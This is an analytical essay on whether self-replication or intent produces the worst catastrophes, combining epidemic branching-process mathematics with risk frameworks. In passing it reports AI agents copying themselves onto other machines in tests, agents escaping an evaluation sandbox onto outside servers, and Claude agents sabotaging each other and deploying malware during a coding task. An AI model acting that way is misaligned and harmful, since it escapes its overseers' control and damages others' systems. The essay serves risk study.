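# Self-replication and the severity of AI catastrophes: does copying or intent produce the worst outcomes?

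## Bounded harm, existential harm and self-replication

Something self-replicates when it uses resources from its surroundings to make working copies of itself that can make further copies. Viruses do this in living cells, and computer worms do it on networks. In 2026, researchers got AI agents to do it on test networks with weak defences. People who study catastrophic risks from AI usually sort them by intent, separating cases where a person uses an AI system to do harm from cases where the system pursues aims that nobody meant it to have. Sorting the risks by whether they involve self-replication can give a different answer about which disasters deserve the most worry.

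Suppose a small terrorist group releases an engineered virus and the police arrest every member within a week. By then the virus is spreading from person to person in several countries, and the group can no longer affect how many people fall ill, even if its members change their minds.

A worm can also escape its author's plan. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program on the Internet. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) estimates that it affected at least one computer in 20. Morris had tried to limit its spread. According to court documents used in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, the worm skipped machines that reported already having a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would make their machines report this falsely. He therefore had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. This was far too often,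 and by the time he was discussing fixes with a friend at Harvard, the worm had spread across the United States.

The last case is an AI agent that copies itself to machines nobody gave it, and part of this has already happened. Palisade Research, a security research group, instructed AI agents to break into other computers and install themselves there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reported that in one run an agent based on Qwen 3.6, a model anyone can download, left a working copy in each of four countries. The test did not measure whether an agent would do this unprompted. As of May 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, knew of no such case outside the laboratory. In October, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that small models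 might be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens. In its own experiments, though, those models still struggled to complete the whole sequence of steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

The virus comes from malice, the worm came from an experiment or vandalism (Orman leaves both readings open), and the AI agent might come from no harmful intent at all. In all three cases, the spread continues without further help from whoever started it. Does the copying or the intent determine how severe the worst case is?

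### Terms

Bounded harm is harm that stops well short of humanity as a whole. The limit may be the actor's effort, or a ceiling at which spread runs out of unprotected hosts, machines or other resources. For example, in November 2026 Malbear Labs described an intrusion in which an AI agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that use its data centre (Infosecurity Magazine, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*). The agent claimed access to what Malbear called millions of patient records, though this may never have been checked with the victims. The harm could be serious, but one human operator roughly set the extent of the attack by choosing the target network, putting three machines off limits and sending prompts such as "Go on" and "Stop".

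An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, including permanent loss of control over its future. A pandemic that killed everyone would be one. So would a world in which AI systems held power that people could never take back, even if billions of people lived on.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system, which includes the telecom intrusion. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. SecurityWeek reported an example in August 2026. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the same shared program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Over four hours of this ordinary coding job, the agents disabled each other's accounts, killed each other's processes and deployed self-replicating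 malware.

A replicator is anything that copies itself, such as a virus, a computer worm, or an AI system that installs itself on new machines. The Morris worm was a replicator whose harm stayed bounded, while an asteroid could end humanity without copying itself. Whether something replicates is therefore separate from how much harm it can do, and any claim that the two are linked needs an argument.

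AI replicators come in two forms, which differ in who controls them. An AI worm is malware that a person launches and that uses an AI model to choose its attacks and spread between machines. In rogue replication, AI agents copy and maintain themselves outside any person's control. The owner of a hijacked machine might not be able to tell which of the two was running on it, and an AI worm would become a case of rogue replication if its author lost control of it, as Morris lost control of his worm.

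A replicator makes copies of itself, so large numbers alone do not make one. A factory can turn out a million drones, but no drone builds another, and production stops when the factory closes. Much of what looks like AI replication is this kind of mass production by an operator. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal cybersecurity evaluations got out of their isolated environment and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents broke into those servers but does not mention them setting up copies of themselves there. OpenAI had started the agents and was paying for the computers they ran on. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a standing network of hijacked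 machines. Such a swarm would be a replicator if its members could install new members on the machines they took.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes the same requirement in its "Recursive Replication" test, in which an agent has to deploy a copy of itself on another machine and the copy has to be able to do the same. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who designed the RepliBench tests, divide the abilities needed into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it processes information), installing and running the model on new computers, and staying there for long periods.

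Palisade's experiment includes a borderline case of self-replication. Models such as Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so in the test these models installed Qwen on the target machine instead. Qwen could continue the chain, but it was a different model from its parent, so strictly only the steps from Qwen to Qwen were self-replication.

### Origin, scaling and endgame

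Most harmful events pose essentially no threat to humanity's survival. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg explain the exceptions as processes that get through three layers of defence. Prevention stops catastrophes from starting, response stops them from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to rebuild if a global catastrophe happens anyway. These layers correspond to the origin, scaling and endgame of an extinction process, and every risk falls into one class at each stage.

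A risk's origin class depends on how many people it takes to trigger the risk and on what those people know and intend. A *natural* risk, such as an asteroid strike, takes nobody. If a fairly small group can trigger the risk, it is *unseen* when the group does not know about the possible harm, an *accident* when the group knows but does not intend harm, and *malicious* when the group intends harm, whether or not it wants extinction. The upper limit for a "small" group is somewhere around a hundred thousand to a million people, so a company or an army unit counts. Risks that take a very large group include *latent* risks, such as burning fossil fuels before anyone understood the effect on the climate, *commons* risks, such as burning them afterwards, and *conflicts*.

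Scaling concerns what happens after people first have a chance to react. A *large* risk is already global by then, as with the asteroid. A *leverage* risk grows through a few very large steps. Nuclear war is the standard example, because a handful of people at the top of a chain of command can set off destruction on a huge scale. A *cascading* risk grows through many moderate steps, like an epidemic. Except in escalating wars, cascades normally continue without anyone deciding to push them further, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggested that automation might create more of them by removing people from the process.

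Self-replication is one of the purest examples of a cascade. This makes it less alarming, because a cascade's many steps give people many chances to intervene, and an early response to exponential growth does far more than a late one. Cascades get past the response layer when people fail to notice them (as with a disease that has a long incubation period), when they move too fast for any response, or when they damage the cooperation that a response would need.

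Killing most people does not by itself end the species, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and people in shelters may survive. The endgame classes describe how a catastrophe could reach them too. A *ubiquity* risk, such as a deadly burst of gamma rays, is everywhere at once. A *vector* risk travels with people to wherever others are. An *agency* risk involves a human or machine that deliberately tries to reach everybody and can therefore anticipate and counter the survivors' plans. The two indirect classes, which cover extinction without killing everyone outright, are damage to the habitat, such as a winter that ends farming for years, and the loss of a capability the species needs in the long run.

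Of the five disasters that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify in this way, two bear directly on copying and intent.

| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious: a small group means to do harm | Cascading: infections lead to further infections | Vector: people carry the disease to other people |
| Unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills humans to pre-empt interference | Unseen: its makers do not know that such an agent could result | Leverage: one jump in the algorithm brings most of the growth in power | Agency: the agent tries to reach everybody |

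The scenario in the AI row is about a system that improves itself, not one that copies itself, and it is labelled leverage on the assumption that a single discrete improvement is the trigger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow that the process could instead be "rapidly cascading". An agent that spread from machine to machine would also cascade, at least in the slow version that Anthropic's researchers call a "digital slime mold", which lives on poorly secured devices. They also imagine a model that rapidly breaks into data centres, as Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reported. That scenario would be closer to leverage if a few data centres supplied most of the computing power the model needed.

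The "unseen" label also fits less well than it did in 2020, when nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave like the agent in the table. Developers who now publish warnings about self-copying models know of the possibility, so if such a model escaped their control, its origin would look more like an accident.

### Where intent and copying enter

In the two rows, intent appears at nearly opposite stages. People who mean harm start the pandemic, but after the release their wishes no longer matter. The disease spreads by infection and reaches remote survivors only if somebody carries it to them. In the AI disaster, nobody means harm at the start, but an agent ends up pursuing survivors on purpose. Intent therefore comes in at the origin and again at the endgame, where it may belong to a machine rather than to the people who started the process, while replication comes in at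 the scaling stage.

This also shows why the word "intent" causes trouble, since in law and morals it usually refers to the origin. *The Morris Worm*, an essay with the same title as Orman's article, notes that ambivalence about Morris's intentions has persisted and that an official investigator found no harmful commands in the code. A court still convicted him. Fear of such blame helps at the prevention layer by deterring people, though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that it also gives them a reason to hide what has gone wrong. Blame has no direct effect on a worm that is already spreading.

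Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the stages together in a short formula for the probability *p* that a given risk causes extinction within some period:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe, once started, becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Because the factors multiply, a risk is most worrying when none of them is close to zero, and halving any one of them halves *p*.

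Suppose, using invented numbers, that a malicious attack that does not replicate has an even chance of happening (*c* = 0.5), a one in a thousand chance of then going global and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone (*e* = 0.001). Its *p* is one in two million. Now suppose an accidental replicator is fifty times less likely to get started (*c* = 0.01) but has a one in ten chance of going global. With *e* unchanged, its *p* is one in a million, twice as high, so replication more than makes up for the missing intent. If that replicator also had a purpose of its own and hunted for survivors, raising *e* to one in ten, *p* would rise to one in ten thousand. In this example, purpose multiplies *p* by 100, the same factor by which replication raises the chance of going global.

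The formula therefore shows that we need to examine how much replication raises *g* and how much purpose raises *e*, but it does not settle the question. It also treats one risk at a time and leaves out interactions between the layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. Those interactions matter for intent, because someone who intends harm can choose a method that is hard to stop, and then a decision at the origin raises *g* and *e* as well as *c*. The formula also covers only extinction, so a permanent loss of control that left people alive would need its own endgame analysis.

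There are three views on what produces the worst outcomes. The replication view is that they come from things that copy themselves, because the harm can grow beyond anything the people who started them put in. The purpose view is that copying alone reaches limits and leaves survivors, so only an agent trying to overcome every defence could cause an existential catastrophe. The central-control view is that the gravest danger comes from concentrated power, such as an arsenal or a dominant AI system, because a few decisions could then do global and lasting damage without any copying.

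## How copying turns a small start into large harm, and where it stops

The three views disagree about how much copying matters, but they can all use the same mathematics of how copies spread. Epidemiologists developed most of it for infectious diseases, and it applies to computers if a "case" means a hijacked machine or a running copy of an AI system instead of an infected person.

### Adding and multiplying

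Suppose 10,000 fraudsters each independently attempt one fraud, with a one in ten chance of success. About 1,000 frauds will succeed, and luck makes little difference to the total. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, is 30, so the total will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. This harm is additive and limited by what people put in, so doubling it takes twice as many fraudsters.

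Suppose one copy of something makes two copies, each of which makes two more. The tenth generation has 1,024 copies and the twentieth has just over a million. The thirty-third would have 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive, without anyone doing anything after the first copy. A small change in the rate of copying has a large effect over many generations. If each copy makes 1.5 new ones on average instead of 2, a reduction of a quarter, the twentieth generation has about 3,300 copies, roughly 1/300 as many.

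*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) draws a similar contrast between thin-tailed and heavy-tailed (or "fat-tailed") probability distributions. When tails are thin, harm builds up over many events, and no single event adds much to the total. Body weight is thin-tailed, since nobody weighs more than about ten average adults. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so a single case can dominate the total, and one person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined.

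Harms that add up rather than multiply can still have a heavy tail if a single event can be enormous by itself, as a nuclear attack can. Copying is one way an event that starts small can grow large enough to fall in the tail.

### Branching processes

The basic model of copying is the branching process. According to Harris's textbook on the subject, Galton and Watson formulated it to study how family names die out, and later researchers used it for genes, neutrons and cosmic rays. The process starts with a single case, which produces a random number of new cases and then stops. Each new case does the same, independently and with the same probabilities. The average number of new cases per case is the reproduction number, R. If a generation has no cases, the process ends.

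Real outbreaks behave like this only at the start, while almost everyone a case meets is still susceptible. *Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009) shows that the approximation is good as long as the number of contacts so far is small compared with the square root of the population. In a city of a million people, there is about a 99.5% chance that the first 100 contacts all reach different people.

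When R is below 1, the expected size of the whole outbreak follows from one line of algebra. Call it T. The first case counts as 1, and it starts R new chains on average, each with an expected size of T:

T = 1 + R × T, so T = 1/(1 − R)

With R = 0.5, an introduction leads to 2 cases on average, including the first. The average rises to 10 cases with R = 0.9 and 100 with R = 0.99. These chains always die out. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains*, estimated an R of about 0.30 for human monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, which implies about 1.4 cases per introduction.

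When R is above 1, the average size of each generation grows without limit, but an individual chain can still die out if the first few cases happen to infect nobody. If a chain dies out with probability q, each new case starts a lasting chain with probability 1 − q, so the first case starts R × (1 − q) lasting chains on average. The original chain dies out if the actual number is zero.

To turn that average into a probability, we need to know how the number of new cases varies. The simplest assumption is that a case has many independent contacts, each with a small chance of passing the infection on. The number of new cases then follows a Poisson distribution. For a Poisson quantity with average *x*, the probability of zero is exp(−*x*), meaning 2.718… raised to the power −*x*. This gives

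q = exp(−R × (1 − q))

The equation always has the solution q = 1, but when R is above 1 the correct solution is the smaller one. You can find it by repeated substitution. With R = 2, putting q = 0 into the right-hand side gives 0.135, putting that in gives 0.177, then 0.193, and the values settle at 0.203. Each value is the share of chains that have ended by a given generation, so 13.5% end with the first case and 17.7% have ended by the next generation. About 20% of single introductions therefore die out even though each case produces two more on average, and two thirds of those end with the first case.

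The chance that every introduction dies out shrinks quickly as the number of introductions grows. With R = 2, five separate introductions would all die out only about once in 2,900 cases. Intent can therefore matter even in this mechanical model, because a person who wants an outbreak can start it in five places, while an accident may well happen in only one.

An outbreak's probability of dying out also depends on how unevenly cases spread the infection. Britton shows that if infectious periods follow an exponential distribution, so some people stay infectious much longer than others, the probability is 1/R, or 50% at R = 2 instead of 20%. He also simulated 10,000 such epidemics in a community of 1,000 people with R = 1.5. In theory 66.7% should have died out, and 67.8% did.

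Some diseases spread far more unevenly. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated, from early data, that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of transmission. It used a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, *k*, that gets smaller as spreading gets more uneven, and estimated *k* at about 0.1 if R was 2.5. Putting these values into the general extinction equation in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* shows that a single introduction would die out about 86% of the time, compared with 11% for Poisson spreading with the same R. Several failed introductions are therefore weak evidence that R is low.

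### Why the worst case changes so much near R = 1

At R = 1, each case causes one new case on average. Every outbreak still ends, but outbreaks can vary widely in size, and in an unlimited population the average size is infinite, as the formula 1/(1 − R) suggests.

Antal and Krapivsky (2012), in *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages*, calculate the probability of each outbreak size in a simple process where each infected person is equally likely to infect someone else or to recover at each step. Half of all outbreaks have one case, an eighth have two and a sixteenth have three. For larger outbreaks, the probability of exactly *n* cases is close to a constant times *n* to the power −3/2, which is a power law with exponent 3/2. They also prove that the exponent is the same for any process with R = 1 in which all cases follow the same rules and the number of new cases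 per case has a finite variance. The details of transmission affect only the constant.

Adding up these probabilities gives the chance of an outbreak with at least *n* cases, which is about 0.56 divided by the square root of *n*. This is 5.6% for 100 cases, 0.56% for 10,000 and 0.056% for a million. The tail is heavy because an outbreak a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer. In the long run, outbreaks of between 10,000 and a million cases therefore account for about nine times as many cases as all smaller outbreaks combined. Anyone who judged the danger from a few dozen past outbreaks would probably have seen none of these large ones.

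Very large outbreaks can be even more likely than this. If an infection has two contagious stages, both exactly balanced in this way, Antal and Krapivsky find that the number of second-stage cases follows a power law with exponent 5/4. Outbreaks at least a hundred times larger are then only about three times rarer.

When R is a little below 1, the power law holds up to a cutoff, beyond which outbreaks quickly become very unlikely. For the simple process above, the cutoff is close to 4/(1 − R)², by Antal and Krapivsky's formula. Halving the gap between R and 1 doubles the average outbreak size but quadruples the cutoff.

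| R | Average number of cases | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 40,000 |

At R = 1, the size of the population limits how large an outbreak can get. An outbreak uses up susceptible people as it grows, which pushes R below 1 and eventually ends it. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky show in *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold* that the size of the largest outbreaks is then proportional to the population to the power 2/3. For 8 billion people, this suggests a maximum of about 4 million, or one person in 2,000. The figure is rough because the scaling rule leaves out a constant factor.

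When R is slightly above 1, the worst case becomes a fixed share of the population. At R = 1.1 the share is about 18%, or 1.4 billion people out of 8 billion. Raising R from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore increases the worst case from a few thousand cases to more than a billion, whereas raising the number of fraudsters by a fifth would increase fraud by about the same proportion.

Ben-Naim and Krapivsky give reasons to expect some real diseases to sit near this threshold. Prevention pushes R down towards 1, and evolution can push up diseases that were just below 1. Outbreak sizes are distributed quite differently further above the threshold. In Britton's simulations with R = 1.5, they fell into two separate groups. Most outbreaks died out early, and nearly all the rest ended within 100 cases of the predicted 583, so the uncertainty with a strong replicator is mostly about whether it takes off. The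 average over all runs should be roughly 194 cases, which falls in the gap between the groups.

A power law in a record of past disasters doesn't show that copying caused them. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012) notes that earthquakes and other natural hazards also follow power laws, sometimes with a cutoff because the Earth is finite, and that processes much simpler than branching can produce the same pattern.

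When Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith allowed for some people infecting many more others than most do, their monkeypox model predicted more isolated cases and more large chains of infection, with fewer in between. But all of their models predicted more long chains than investigators had seen in Congo. The infection may have been running out of susceptible people nearby, which would have limited how long the chains could grow.

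### Deriving the ceiling

How many people catch a disease that does take off? Let N be the population and *z* the share who catch it before it ends. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a short derivation that only requires counting transmissions:

- In total, *z*N people catch the disease, and each of them passes on R transmissions on average. Some of these go to people who have already had it and have no effect.
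- The outbreak therefore produces R*z*N transmissions, which is R*z* for each member of the population.
- If transmissions land at random, the number a person receives follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of receiving none is exp(−R*z*).
- The people who receive none are exactly the ones who never catch the disease, and they make up a share 1 − *z* of the population.

Setting the last two quantities equal gives the final-size equation:

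*z* = 1 − exp(−R*z*)

Repeated substitution also solves this equation. With R = 2, starting from *z* = 1 gives 0.865, then 0.823, then 0.807, and eventually 0.797. This is one minus the 0.203 found earlier for chains that die out by chance, because replacing q with 1 − *z* turns one equation into the other. *Approximating the epidemic curve* (2013) explains the link by running the process backwards. It starts from one person and traces everybody who could have infected them, then everybody who could have infected those people. If this backward chain dies out quickly, the person probably escapes infection. In the Poisson version, backward chains die out as often as forward ones.

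| R | Share who catch it | People who never catch it, out of 8 billion | Share to immunise beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 3.3 billion | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 billion | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 480 million | 67% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 56 million | 80% |

The last column comes from Britton's treatment of vaccination. If a share *v* of the population is immune before the disease arrives, R falls to R × (1 − *v*). A major outbreak is impossible if this reduced value is 1 or less, which happens when *v* is at least 1 − 1/R. With R = 2, immunity in half the population is enough to protect the other half from a major outbreak.

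An outbreak that runs its course goes well past this threshold. With R = 2, the number of people infected at one time starts to fall when half the population has caught the disease, since each case then infects one other person on average. But many people are still infectious then, and the disease spreads from them to another 30% of the population before the outbreak ends. Protection below the threshold also helps a lot. If 40% of people are immune at the start, R drops from 2 to 1.2, and about 19% of the population catches the disease instead of 80%.

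Uneven spreading strongly affects whether an outbreak takes off, but it doesn't change these ceilings as long as everyone is equally susceptible, because only the average, R, appears in the equation. It can change them if the people who spread the disease most also catch it most easily. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* explains that very sociable people may do both, so that an outbreak runs out of its main spreaders early. People who are more infectious for biological reasons needn't be easier to infect, so they can keep driving an outbreak throughout.

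### From cases to deaths

The equation for *z* contains nothing about how ill people become. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* makes this explicit in a larger model that includes hospital and intensive-care admissions. The parameters for those admissions affect the burden of illness but drop out of the final-size equation. Deaths need a separate factor:

deaths = population × *z* × fatality rate

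The fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. With 8 billion people and R = 3, a fatality rate of 1% means about 75 million deaths. At 50%, about 3.8 billion people die and 4.2 billion survive, of whom about 480 million were never infected and 3.8 billion recovered. If every infection is fatal, 7.5 billion people die and only the 480 million who were never infected remain.

Once R is about 3, the death toll usually depends more on the fatality rate than on R. Raising R from 3 to 5 adds less than 6% to the death toll, while doubling the fatality rate doubles it. Extinction depends more on the number of survivors, and both R and the fatality rate have to be extreme to cause it. With R = 5 and a fatality rate of 99%, about 135 million people would still be alive: 56 million who never caught the disease and 79 million who recovered.

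If every infection were fatal, R would have to be about 23 for the expected number of survivors among 8 billion people to fall below one. When R is large, nearly everyone catches the disease, and the share who escape is close to exp(−R). Even this figure assumes that everyone on Earth mixes with everyone else. An isolated submarine crew doesn't, so the disease wouldn't reach them however high R was.

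A higher fatality rate may also lower R. In Britton's model, R is the rate of infectious contacts multiplied by the average time a person stays infectious. Death usually ends that time, so a disease that kills sooner has a lower R, all else being equal. The effect may be small if people die long after they have passed the infection on.

For a computer worm, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and the damage per machine replaces the fatality rate. The same is true for AI systems that copy themselves, except that N counts only the vulnerable machines powerful enough to run a copy.

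### What the equations leave out

R is the average number of new cases each case causes, so it doesn't measure speed. With R = 2, the twentieth generation has about a million cases. People have about 20 weeks to respond if each generation takes a week, but only 20 minutes if it takes a minute. Britton shows that the length of a major outbreak grows with the logarithm of the population, so when cases double each generation, a population a thousand times larger adds only about ten generations to the growth phase.

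The equations also assume that people don't change their behavior during an outbreak. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that the standard derivation fails if people take more precautions as a disease becomes common, because someone infected early then has more chances to pass it on than someone infected late. Such precautions generally reduce the total number of infections, and patching can do the same for computers. If owners install a patch before a worm arrives, it works like vaccination, and the threshold 1 − 1/R applies. The effect of a patch released during the outbreak depends on how fast owners install it and how fast the worm spreads, and R measures neither.

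In most networks, some people or machines have far more connections than others, so random mixing describes them poorly. *Quarantines as a Targeted Immunization Strategy* (2020) discusses networks in which the number of connections follows a power law. If such a network were infinite, the threshold for an outbreak would be zero for a wide range of exponents. Measures such as masks could slow the spread and reduce the total number infected, but they couldn't rule out an outbreak. Real networks are finite and have a threshold, although it gets lower as the network grows. An outbreak just above the threshold is small, so it may miss most of the network even where high connectivity makes it easier to spread.

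Evolution can change R. A disease with R = 0.9 can't cause an epidemic, but each introduction leads to 10 cases on average, compared with 1.4 for a disease with R = 0.3, so the first has about seven times as many opportunities to mutate into a form with R above 1. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith treat unusually long chains of transmission as a possible warning that this has happened.

A replicator that learns would more seriously violate the assumptions of the final-size equation, which takes R and the susceptible population as given and treats immunity as permanent. An AI worm that found a new way into patched machines would make them susceptible again, raising the ceiling while the worm was still spreading. Viruses can also get around immunity, but they do so through mutation and selection, without examining the defence. How much higher the ceiling could go depends on how quickly an AI system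 finds new weaknesses compared with how quickly defenders fix them, which the equations don't model.

These complications affect how many hosts a replicator reaches but don't determine what it does to them. A replicator with R = 5 and a fatality rate of zero would reach 99.3% of the population without killing anyone. The complications also don't give it a way to find groups that have cut themselves off. Replication provides reach, which mostly affects the chance of going global (*g*). The chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction (*e*) depends heavily on two separate factors, lethality and completeness.

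## The case that replication, not intent, makes the worst outcomes

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) is the best-known statement of the replication view. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. He feared the newer technologies more, for two reasons.

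One of Joy's reasons was that more people would be able to misuse the newer technologies. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large, but he expected individuals and small groups to need only knowledge. His other reason was that a bomb "is blown up only once", whereas one robot can become many.

Joy gave little weight to who might release a replicator, or why. His main worry about genetic engineering was that military use, an accident or terrorism could create a "White Plague", the contagious and selective disease in a Frank Herbert novel. He also thought a simple laboratory accident could release tiny self-copying machines that destroyed all life, a scenario known as "grey goo".

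After 25 years of work on computer networks, he considered replication there a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. He feared the newer replicators more because they could do damage in the physical world.

### Spread as a separate question from cause

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about probability and risk, and four colleagues make a more general argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, which distinguishes harm that stays local from harm that spreads widely and becomes irreversible. Someone who crosses the road at the wrong moment may die, but this doesn't cause other people to make the same mistake. When harm is local, people can use past data to weigh it against the benefits, because a miscalculation does limited damage. Taleb and colleagues want anyone proposing an activity whose harm can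 spread to everyone to show that it is safe, since evidence of total ruin would come too late to use.

Taleb and colleagues' main example compares nuclear energy with genetically modified crops. They think a small amount of nuclear power creates local risks that people can study and manage, though the risks from a large amount might not be local or manageable. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread, so in their view even a small amount creates a global risk. The example illustrates well how harm can be independent of the amount people introduce, but it is a weak case against the crops because a gene can spread widely without hurting anyone. Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody has tested the long-term effects properly. That would show that the harm is unknown, not that it is likely to be large.

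*Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, January 2020) applied the same reasoning to the new coronavirus. It recommended restricting travel before anyone had reliable estimates of how contagious or deadly the virus was. The advice would have been the same for a natural outbreak, a laboratory leak or an attack.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) separately categorizes the critical system a catastrophe damages (such as the food supply), the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. The spread mechanisms include biological replicators such as bacteria, digital replicators such as computer worms, and cultural replicators, which are ideas that encourage people to pass them on. A pandemic that starts because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases can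 spread in the same way as one that starts with a laboratory leak, even though different failures led to them.

### What Amodei took from Joy

Dario Amodei of Anthropic quoted Joy's essay at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026) covered it the next day in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei mostly took up Joy's point about access. An ellipsis in his quotation removes the sentence in which Joy says that self-replication hugely amplifies the destruction.

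Amodei reads Joy as saying that mass destruction takes both motive and ability. The few people with the skill to release a plague usually have good careers and a lot to lose, so they rarely want to do it. A disturbed loner might want to but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give loners the ability of a trained virologist. In this version of the argument, intent is essential because AI is dangerous when it helps people who already want to kill.

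Amodei also refers to replication when he explains why biology worries him most. He points out that the Unabomber, the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters and the cult Aum Shinrikyo didn't use contagious agents. Contagious agents spread by themselves, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. He is less worried about cyberattacks, partly because they are much less likely to kill people. Intent therefore mainly affects how likely he thinks an attack is, and replication affects how many people he thinks it could kill.

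This doesn't make Amodei a supporter of the replication view, because he thinks people should probably worry substantially more about governments and other powerful actors using AI to seize power, which wouldn't require self-replication.

### The argument in premises

The replication view can be written as a short argument:

1. An act that doesn't replicate can only do as much harm as the actor's own resources allow.
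2. A replicator takes the resources for new copies from its surroundings, so it can do far more harm than the actor's own resources would allow.
3. This is true whether the actor meant harm, made a mistake or was an AI system.
4. Therefore the most extreme harms come from replicators, whether malice, an accident or an AI system released them.

Joy comes closest to holding all four claims. Taleb and colleagues would replace "replicators" with the broader category of things that propagate. Avin and colleagues support separating how a threat spreads from what causes it, but they don't claim that replicators are the worst threat.

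### Large harms without copying

Many attacks fit the first premise well. Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by releasing sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Killing a thousand times as many people in the same way would have taken roughly a thousand similar attacks. The anthrax letters fit too, even though anthrax is a living bacterium, because copying lets harm grow beyond what the actor's resources allow only if the copies reach new victims. Anthrax multiplies inside a victim but doesn't normally spread between people, so the number of victims depended on what the sender posted.

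But an actor's own resources can be enormous. Joy called nuclear arsenals an "extinction threat" and thought that cutting the world's nuclear weapons to 100 would end it. That harm depends directly on how much people supply, since fewer bombs would mean less destruction. The argument therefore needs another premise, that nobody can supply enough to threaten humanity without replication. This is plausible for a terrorist group but, if Joy was right about nuclear weapons, false for the largest nuclear powers.

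The first premise also has exceptions, because things other than replicators can draw on their surroundings. Avin and colleagues note that an asteroid strike, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Dust doesn't copy itself, but it can do global damage because air carries it around the world and crops everywhere need light. Taleb and colleagues give the 2008 financial crisis as an example of propagation. Firms had become so dependent on one another that a shock that might have stayed local became global.

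An episode in Joy's essay shows that the damage a self-sustaining reaction does depends on how much fuel it can reach. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons, but it stops once the material in the bomb has been used up or blown apart. A self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere would have had fuel all around the planet, so it could have destroyed the world rather than just the test site. A revised calculation put the chance of this at three in a million, and the physicist Edward Teller said that he later ruled it out completely.

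We could fix the premise by limiting it to acts that neither replicate nor start any other process that feeds on its surroundings. The premise would then be nearly true by definition, but the conclusion would apply to fires, famines and financial crises as well as replicators.

Some routes to existential catastrophe don't start with any single destructive act. Joy quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose murders he condemns but whose reasoning he partly accepts. In one scenario, people hand over more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated to run without them and turning them off would be suicidal. That would be a permanent loss of control even if no machine copied itself and nobody wanted it to happen. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues more broadly that existential outcomes could come from interactions between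 many social and natural processes, some of which wouldn't look like global threats on their own.

A narrower conclusion still holds for people with few resources. They can cause a global catastrophe only by starting something that feeds on its surroundings or by gaining control over something powerful that others have built, such as a nuclear arsenal. Among things that feed on their surroundings, replicators are especially worrying because a virus or a program can start very small. This conclusion also fits Joy's emphasis on individuals and small groups better than a claim about every extreme harm would.

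### Does "not tied to input" mean "without limit"?

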